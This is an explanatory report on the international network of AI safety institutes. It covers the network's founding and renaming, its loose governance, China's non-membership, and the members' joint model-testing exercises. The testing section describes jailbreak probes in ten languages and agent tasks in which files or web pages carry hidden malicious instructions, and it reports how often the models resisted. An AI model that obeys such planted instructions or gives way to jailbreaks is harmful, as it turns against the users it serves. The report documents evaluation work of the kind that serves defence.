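# The international network of AI safety institutes and whether China should take part

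## What AI safety institutes are and how they came to form a network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public bodies that test advanced AI models and compare their testing methods. These models are the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The network's members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. China, the second-largest developer of advanced AI models, is not a member.

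### What a safety institute is

A safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some go by other names. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, and Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the three earliest institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. All three had technical staff inside government who worked almost entirely on the safety of advanced AI, and none had the power to regulate. Most institutes had around $10 million a year in late 2024, and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic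 and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Britain's budget was far larger, at about £50 million a year.

Unlike a regulator, a safety institute normally cannot fine a company or keep its product off the market. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the British government presented to Parliament, said that the new institute would not be a regulator, would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not try to declare any system "safe". The institute reports its findings, and ministers and developers decide how to act on them. The European Union is the exception in the network because its representative, the AI Office, also enforces the EU's AI Act.

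Institutes are harder to distinguish from standards bodies. Standards bodies write specifications that a whole industry can follow, while institutes mostly produce tests and results, some of which may later be used in a standard. But the US government placed its institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Japanese institute's tasks include creating standards. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts consider the institutes partly redundant because of this overlap.

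AI companies have their own safety teams, which run many of the same tests with better access to the model. The UK Government argued against leaving the work to them because outsiders could not verify their results, the companies shared no common standard of quality, and some tests require secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that only a government holds. But an institute without legal powers relies largely on a company's goodwill to see an unreleased model, which limits its independence. Critics have asked whether such a close relationship leaves the institute impartial.

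CSIS compares the arrangement to crash testing, in which a US road-safety agency tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison is a fair description of each party's role, except that the British institute declined to certify models as safe, which ruled out anything like a rating.

### How institutes test a model

The institutes' basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. A simple evaluation consists of a few hundred multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, marked by computer. To check safeguards, testers might try to persuade the model to help with a crime and count how often it does.

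A model's test scores depend heavily on how the tester asks. Suppose a model refuses a harmless chemistry question because the wording resembles a request for a poison. The tester rewrites the prompt, the model answers correctly, and the score goes up although the model is the same. Drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts or tools is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guide for outside testers, warns that too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, and that too much tailoring to one test also distorts the estimate. Two institutes can therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about it, which is a large part of why governments want to compare methods.

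The timing of a test also matters. In pre-release testing, an outside body examines a model before the developer makes it available, while there is still time to fix problems. This requires the developer's cooperation, since nobody else has the model yet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2024 that the company was working on an agreement to give the American institute early access to its next model. UK AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute, had reported some months earlier that it had begun such tests.

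Institutes need no such permission to test open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, once they are released. Developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run and test it. Institutes in different countries can therefore download the same file and compare results. Criminals can download it too, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of an international expert review of February 2026, notes that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. The November 2025 update of that review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models by less than a year.

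### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In April 2023, the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, and officials began building a testing team. That team became the AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit.

China attended the summit and signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but did not create an organisation or set rules for one. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese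 vice minister who attended, said that China was willing to step up dialogue on AI safety and contribute to an international mechanism with broad participation. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had chaired one of the round tables, went further. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he said that every country should have something like a safety institute and that the institutes should then work together in a network.

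On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not on the list. The governments planned to work towards shared testing methods, have outside testers examine models before and after deployment, and share results where they could do so securely. They also mentioned working with other governments that had "aligned interests", a much narrower group than the one in the previous day's declaration.

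From the first summit on, China belonged to the group that had agreed on the risks in general terms, while the joint work on testing grew out of a second group.

### Seoul, May 2024

More institutes appeared over the next six months. Japan opened one in February 2024, the EU set up its AI Office, Canada promised C$50 million for an institute, and South Korea announced one at the second summit, which it hosted with Britain on 21 and 22 May. The American and British institutes also agreed in April to work closely together.

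The two days of the Seoul summit produced different texts from different groups of governments, so China's part in it is easy to muddle. On 21 May, national leaders met by video, and the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley Park adopted the Seoul Declaration. Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is the network's founding document. The signatories intended to make their technical methods compatible. They listed steps they might take together, such as exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations jointly, and declared an ambition to develop "an international network among key partners". They did not name the partners or say how a country might become one.

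China signed neither text, and it seems never to have had the chance. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, says that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting and that the British had done the same the year before. The official documents do not mention invitations, but they are consistent with this account because they place China only at the second day's talks.

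Those talks took place in person on 22 May. The UK Government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes twenty governments, China's among them, as well as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The ministers' session ended with a third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union committed to developing common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The UK Government's press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, does not list China among the signatories but states that it attended in person and engaged in the discussions. A record by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also shows that China took part but did not sign. Of the twenty governments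 listed as participants, only China's did not sign. The signatories also included eight countries that were not on the participants' list, among them Kenya and Mexico.

The Ministerial Statement thus appears to be the only one of the three texts that China could have signed but did not. Its reasons are not public. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) suggests that China may not have signed the Seoul Declaration because it is reluctant to join arrangements that it considers centred on the West. The lack of an invitation is a simpler explanation in that case, but reluctance would better explain why China did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large models, did join fifteen other firms in voluntary commitments to publish how they measure and limit the risks of their models.

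### San Francisco, November 2024

The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco, where the members adopted a *Mission statement* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) on 21 November. They chose four areas of work: research, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The United States became the network's first chair.

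Nine of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent, all except Germany and Italy, became founding members of the network. The tenth founder, Kenya, had not signed. According to CSIS, neither Kenya nor Australia had yet said clearly whether it would set up an institute. Founders evidently did not need to have signed the statement or to have a working institute, so the lack of these cannot by itself explain China's absence.

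China had no obvious candidate, however. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed in name, and some writers treated it as China's equivalent of a safety institute. Araujo and colleagues examined it in autumn 2024 and found little sign of government involvement, no Chinese-language website, and no clear evidence that the projects listed on its English website went beyond what its participants would have done anyway.

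NIST announced in its fact sheet on the launch (2024) that scientists from governments outside the network would join the meeting's technical discussions, but did not name those governments. It also described a first joint testing exercise, in which American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Llama 3.1 405B and saw how much small differences in method can change a result. The members promised in their mission statement to engage partners "in all regions of the world", but set out no procedure for admitting new members. Membership had not changed by July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members.

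### What taking part would mean

The question of whether China should "join" is too vague, because the members' joint activities differ greatly in how much they reveal. Members write and publish general guidance on testing, and they run joint exercises on models that anyone can download. They may also share results from their domestic tests, which for some members include tests of unreleased models.

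China would also need an institution to represent it in the network. Since February 2025, one candidate has been the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of Chinese institutions presented as the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. Whether it can speak for the government or run its own tests directly affects what other members could expect from it.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes three levels of participation, with core members who have full decision-making powers, associates who see selected resources, and observers who contribute expertise to particular projects. A government might accept a Chinese observer in a working group on test design but refuse China a vote, or welcome a Chinese team to one exercise without promising anything further.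 The case for Chinese participation therefore depends on the activity, the Chinese body involved, and the level at which it takes part. For example, an argument for letting a Chinese scientist help draft a public guide to grading test answers does not by itself justify sending a Chinese state body the results of tests on an unreleased American model.

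## How the network is organised

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was created without a treaty, and its members work from a mission statement they adopted in San Francisco. The statement describes the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The parties to it are the institutes and government offices themselves. They say what they "intend" and "plan" to do, and the statement sets no penalty for a member that ignores it.

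The members make cautious commitments in their four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They plan to share their most relevant research results and to give other countries information and technical tools. Their work on testing "may include" joint exercises and the exchange of results from domestic tests. The description of every area includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides for itself how much to share.

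### Decisions and admission

Shortly before the first meeting, CSIS described the network as having no leader and working by consensus or through projects that members could opt in to. The network worked this way by default, since the Seoul Statement of Intent does not mention leadership or voting. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch, the members were to use the San Francisco meeting to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet. If they reached any decisions, they have not published them.

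The network has not published a written rule on admission or observers either. IAPS observed in November 2024 that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, and called it a gathering of entities rather than an entity itself. Neither the mission statement nor the members' announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 set out such a procedure.

Kenya's entry is the nearest thing to a precedent for adding a member. According to CSIS, US cabinet secretaries Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken announced in September 2024 that Kenya, rather than Germany or Italy, would be the last of the initial members. There is no public record of how the other governments agreed to this. If the members still work by consensus, any one of them could block a newcomer, but they could also invite one at any time without amending anything.

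The network had no budget in 2024, and no public information suggests that it has acquired one since. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each donor controlled its own share. South Korea, for instance, channelled its $1.8 million a year through its own institute's programme.

### Chair, coordinator and meetings

The American institute was the network's first chair. In practice, it shared the work of a secretariat with the British institute, and IAPS lists organising meetings and passing on information among the tasks. In December 2025, Britain took on a new role as Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. It mentions neither authority over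 other members nor what happened to the American institute's role as chair.

The press release also gives no term for the coordinator. In a February 2026 post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute refers to its role as coordinator "in 2026" and promises to lead the drafting of more detailed guidance that year. The wording suggests a one-year post. If so, the members will soon have to choose a successor or extend Britain's term.

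Members meet about every six months, usually alongside a large machine-learning conference. After the San Francisco meeting, the institutes' directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. The American institute hosted the whole group in San Diego that December, and the group met again in Seoul in July 2026. The members had also planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Attendance appears to be voluntary. Australia's Department of Industry (2025) listed representatives of nine members at the Vancouver meeting, but none from Kenya. The members divide the work. According to the same account, Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, and Singapore and Britain led the latest joint testing exercise.

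### What the network cannot do

The network cannot bind its members, make a developer hand over a model, or license a release. Its inability to make developers hand over models has mattered most, because the leading closed models belong to a few American companies that choose which governments see them early. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the model too dangerous to release. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Eight of the network's ten members therefore had no access to it.

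Even Britain's access proved fragile. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold unreleased models until American authorities judged them secure. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that the administration reversed this in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites the Telegraph's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives talk. He was confident that testing would resume but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain was relying on another country's technology. For some weeks, one member of the network had kept its coordinator from testing the most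 important models, and the mission statement contained no remedy.

In 2024, IAPS advised against seeking early access to unreleased models for the network as a whole. Technical details of the models could leak through members with weaker cybersecurity. Companies also probably cooperated with the UK and US governments because those governments could put pressure on them at home, which the network cannot do.

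The network's guidance could still gain legal force indirectly. The European Commission's AI Office had to draw up codes of practice for developers under the EU's AI Act, and CSIS pointed out that it might borrow from the network's work if that work was mature enough. Most of these developers were American, which CSIS gave as one reason for the United States to stay in the network.

### The change of name

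The members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name at the San Diego meeting. The UK government attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and to the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Narayan called trust the foundation of progress. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, argued that the approach to evaluating advanced AI has to be global because developers build and deploy it globally. None of them explained why the members removed the word "safety", which appears in the press release only as part of the old name. Britain and the United States had already removed it from the names of their own institutes.

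NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American institute with founding the network and presents American participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim is hard to reconcile with Chinese participation, even if Beaumont meant "global" to include China.

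The network's work has narrowed towards testing, though less abruptly than its new name suggests. Testing was one of its four areas from the start, but the San Francisco meeting also covered AI-generated content and how to assess the risks of advanced systems. Research on AI-generated content was still on the agenda in July 2025. Since the renaming, the members have published mostly on how to set the aim of a test, draw out a model's abilities and report the result. In February 2026 they listed eight points of agreement and five open questions. Perhaps surprisingly for a safety body, one of the open questions was whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. The UK AI Security Institute says the main concern for the next round of guidance is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

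A focus on method makes the network's output easier to share with outsiders, because advice on how to score a test reveals less than a finding about a particular model.

### How the members differ

The ten members differ widely in size, age and the kind of body they belong to. CSIS expected the EU's AI Office, the only regulator among them, to have about 50 staff in its safety unit alone. Japan's institute is part of an agency that promotes information technology, South Korea's belongs to a government-funded research institute, and Singapore's is at a university. Australia helped found the network but opened its AI security centre only in 2026, more than a year later.

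The widest gap in money and influence is between Britain and the United States. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one because it adds a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, to the American budget. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI.

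Neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to do anything. UK AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained, and the institute shares much of its work only with selected agencies and companies. It nonetheless plays a part in the British government's decisions. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The publication Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released alongside three of their 2026 models, and found that they credited the British institute with discovering several weaknesses but did not credit the American one with any.

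### The American institute in 2026

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting director. In November, the institute still had no permanent head.

The US institute has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Days later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute to stop issuing public assessments while the government carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted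 in the Hindustan Times. The institute continued testing internally. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish where possible, and cited its reports on Chinese models as an example of what the public would lose. The Associated Press found in November that the institute had not resumed publication.

In the autumn, control of the institute moved towards the White House. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced President Trump's order of 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the institute's present name follows that order. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official attributed the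 move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the institute's findings could now be altered or suppressed under political pressure, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it attention and money.

CAISSI may have less freedom to share what it knows with the network. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the classified cyber assessments, and foreign institutes are unlikely to get easier access. Work on general methods has fared better. In July, a month after the halt, the network completed its first guide for outside testers, based partly on a NIST document.

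### Germany and India are also outside

Germany, like China, has an interest in AI testing but no seat in the network. It signed the Seoul Statement of Intent in 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to create an institute until 8 June 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision as fulfilling the 2024 commitment. On 1 September, Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) reported that the institute had opened in Berlin under the ministries for digital affairs and the interior. Two days later, Wählisch (2026) noted in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had yet to settle many of the questions that would determine what the institute could achieve.

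The network's July 2026 list of members predates the opening, so Germany's absence from it is little indication of whether Germany will join. Germany is already represented indirectly through the European Union, but so is France, which also has its own seat.

India has no such say. The New York Times lists it among the countries with an institute similar to Britain's, and the members chose its AI summit in February 2026 as a meeting place, yet India was not on the July list of members either. Having an institute evidently does not guarantee membership, and a country can be outside the network without being a rival of its members. China could therefore be absent without having been specifically banned, though American hostility may well be enough to keep it out.

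### Designs from outside analysts

Several groups proposed a firmer structure before the San Francisco meeting. The most detailed was the three-tier membership that IAPS suggested:

- **Core members** would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shared, and would need strong cybersecurity for that reason.
- **Associate members** would join working groups and see selected material, but have no vote. IAPS meant this tier mainly for countries new to the field, and also for those with serious safety work whom core members hesitated to trust.
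- **Observers** could be companies, universities, international organisations or individuals, and would have no formal part in decisions.

IAPS proposed trying out newcomers in temporary working groups, so that a failed partnership would end when the project did. It also proposed a small secretariat for the network, with permanent British and American staff and one to three places that rotated among other core members.

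CSIS urged the members to choose a few achievable projects, publish their goals, and give more say to those who contributed more. It favoured admitting new countries only once they had shown they could contribute, because a larger group of weak members would slow the work.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD.AI website drawing on a report by the think tank The Future Society, compares three kinds of secretariat. A secretariat that rotates between countries, as in the G7, spreads influence but loses experience at each handover. A permanent office in one country is more stable, though others may suspect the host of bias. An international organisation such as the OECD or the UN would lend legitimacy and bring in countries without institutes, but it would make decisions more slowly and find it harder to deal with companies. *Safer together* also calls for clear membership criteria and suggests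 that members recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer need not repeat the same test in every country.

The members have done some of what these analysts proposed, mainly the parts that required no formal rules. It is not known whether they were following the advice.

| Proposal | Source | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement of goals | CSIS | Adopted in November 2024, without deadlines |
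| Common approach to testing | CSIS | First guide completed in July 2026 |
| Meetings every six months | CSIS | Roughly the practice |
| More say for larger contributors | CSIS | No public rule; Britain, with the largest known budget among the national institutes, coordinates |
| Three membership tiers | IAPS | No sign of adoption; public lists show one class of member |
| Secretariat | IAPS, *Safer together* | None announced; the coordinator does part of the job |
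| Clear membership criteria | CSIS, *Safer together* | None public |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | *Safer together* | None announced |

Outsiders, including scientists from non-member governments, can be invited to take part without formal status. Companies and technical organisations attended the San Diego meeting, and civil society groups attended the one in Seoul. Each invitation covers only one discussion, whereas an observer under the IAPS plan would have a defined role for the length of a project.

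## What the members test and publish together

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the network's members published results from three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared methods. The main aim was to learn how to test together, so the reports cover method more than how dangerous any model is. The network's announcements of February and July 2026 do not mention a fourth exercise.

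### The pilot on Llama 3.1

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, just before the network's first meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests academic knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes were trying out the procedure, and they concede in the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that at least GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell them anything new about the model.

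On the maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had asked the model to reason step by step and had first shown it eight solved problems, with Singapore and the United States using the same eight. To find out why their scores differed, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

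In the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The teams did not declare any of these scores correct, because how much work should go into a prompt depends on what the test is for.

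Only the American institute ran the multilingual test. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team wrote its examples of reasoning in English even when testing other languages, which may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, and every member except the United States took part. The three countries presented it in Paris in February 2025, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

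The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). They translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or not, and staff at the institutes checked its classifications and overruled those they disagreed with.

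One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The report does not reveal which was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, by at most 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages.

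The judge model was a weak point of the method. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in English. Errors of that size could create or hide a gap between languages if nobody checked them. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. One prompt was a question about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The tested model explained that the hair must have its root and be stored properly, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the act.

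Translation caused other problems. The Canadian institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues also caution that the results come from a single run in each language and that most languages had few graders.

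### AI agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. The same nine members took part, and the network published the results to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate strands.

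Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password.

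The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. These rates are well below those for conversation in the previous exercise, though the models and tasks were different. Grades from two judge models differed from the human grades even more often than before, on 15% to 41% of tasks depending on the judge and the language.

A pass did not always mean the agent was safe. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought the agents' Farsi was too poor for them to carry out the instructions, and expected them to become less safe as it improved. The French institute pointed out that the overall pass rate is hard to interpret because the agent passes some tasks by refusing and others by finishing the job. In English, the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for practical reasons.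 Translated tools failed when someone had changed a name in the task but not in the program.

Britain led the strand on cyberattacks. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from another benchmark, Intercode. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Although the United States did not take part, the testers used its institute's version of Cybench. They gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Then they changed one setting at a time.

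Most of the changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered far more, since the better model solved about two-thirds of the Intercode challenges but only about a tenth of those in Cybench. Doubling the token limit barely helped. That model used up its tokens in 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but mostly by repeating plans that had already failed. More randomness in its answers also lowered its score, while the other model was largely unaffected. (Seah and colleagues name the wrong model in their summary of this result, apparently by mistake.)

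Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Another needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and neither model solved it. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more capable model might have found a way round them, so they do not explain every failure, but they probably made both models look weaker than they were.

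### Why two institutes score the same model differently

Differences in prompts and elicitation effort probably explain most of the gap in the pilot's reading test. One institute may ask a question as an ordinary user would, while another tries dozens of wordings and reports the best score. The first is measuring typical use and the second the model's upper limit, so both can be right.

Sampling settings also affect test results. A model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Other settings limit the number of words it can choose from. In the cyber tests, one of the two models was less sensitive to temperature, possibly because it had such a limit and the other did not. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of how the computers process requests. Companies that host the same open-weight model may also compress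 it or reduce the amount of text it can take in.

Token limits can cut a model off before it reaches its answer, as happened in the pilot. A very high limit costs more and may bring no benefit, as with Cybench.

Scoring rules can change the result even when the answers are identical. Suppose a model solves a challenge in three of ten attempts. An institute that averages the attempts gives it 30%, while one that asks whether the model ever succeeded gives it full marks. Mixed results were common on Intercode, where one model had them on 45 of the 79 challenges and the other on 39. Averaging is suited to measuring reliability, but counting any success may be better for assessing misuse, because a criminal can keep trying.

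### When a difference could be chance

Even with identical methods, two institutes that use different samples of tasks will rarely get exactly the same score. Suppose one gives a model 100 tasks and it solves 60%, while another gives it 100 similar tasks and it solves 50%. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07,

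or 7 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is only 1.4 times as large. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time.

With 400 tasks each, the gap between the same scores has a standard error of 3.5 points. The gap is almost three times that error, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 200 comparisons. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive when an agent needs hours for each task or an expert has to grade the answers.

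The Canadian institute gives a similar example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for Canada's industry department (ISED). If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, roughly the range of scores to expect on similar questions. Another model that scores 87% may therefore not be any better.

The formula assumes the two samples are independent. If both institutes use the same tasks, they can compare results task by task, which usually gives a smaller error. Repeating a task also helps up to a point. In the cyber tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A tester learns less about hacking in general from ten attempts at each of 79 challenges than from one attempt at each of 790.

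Two institutes can test the same model and get scores that differ by more than chance is likely to explain. In the pilot's reading test, the British and American scores were more than 9 points apart, with margins of error below half a point. An institute that sees such a gap should check the prompts, settings and scoring code before concluding that the model has changed.

The American and British institutes have developed more elaborate statistical methods for this purpose. The British institute used its HiBayES software in the cyber tests to separate the effect of each setting from the difficulty of the tasks. In a February 2026 report, NIST applied related methods to 22 leading models and found that these methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

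### The consensus of February 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from their San Diego meeting. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and choose settings that fit that purpose. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check the results for errors even when money is short. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, state how uncertain the results are, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists understand. Tests should also take account of different languages and cultures.

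Few professional testers would object to any of this, and the members left the harder choices open. They listed five unresolved questions: the use of risk models, what to prioritise with limited resources, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI product rather than the model inside it.

NIST said that the members' consensus reflected many of the American institute's own efforts, including NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide the institute had released for public comment two weeks earlier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and divides it into three parts, on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft paid too much attention to accuracy, and wanted NIST to make reliability a main aim of testing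 too.

### The first guide, July 2026

The members completed their own guide for the Seoul meeting in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it for detail. It is written for a narrower audience, outside testers who use existing benchmarks, and gives more specific advice on elicitation. Its advice corresponds to the first two parts of the NIST draft and does not cover how to interpret results.

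The guide's rule on comparability addresses the problem that the pilot exposed. Testers should always score answers the same way across models. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. They should keep the prompt fixed if they want to know which model handles it better, but they may need a different prompt for each model if they want to know the best each can do.

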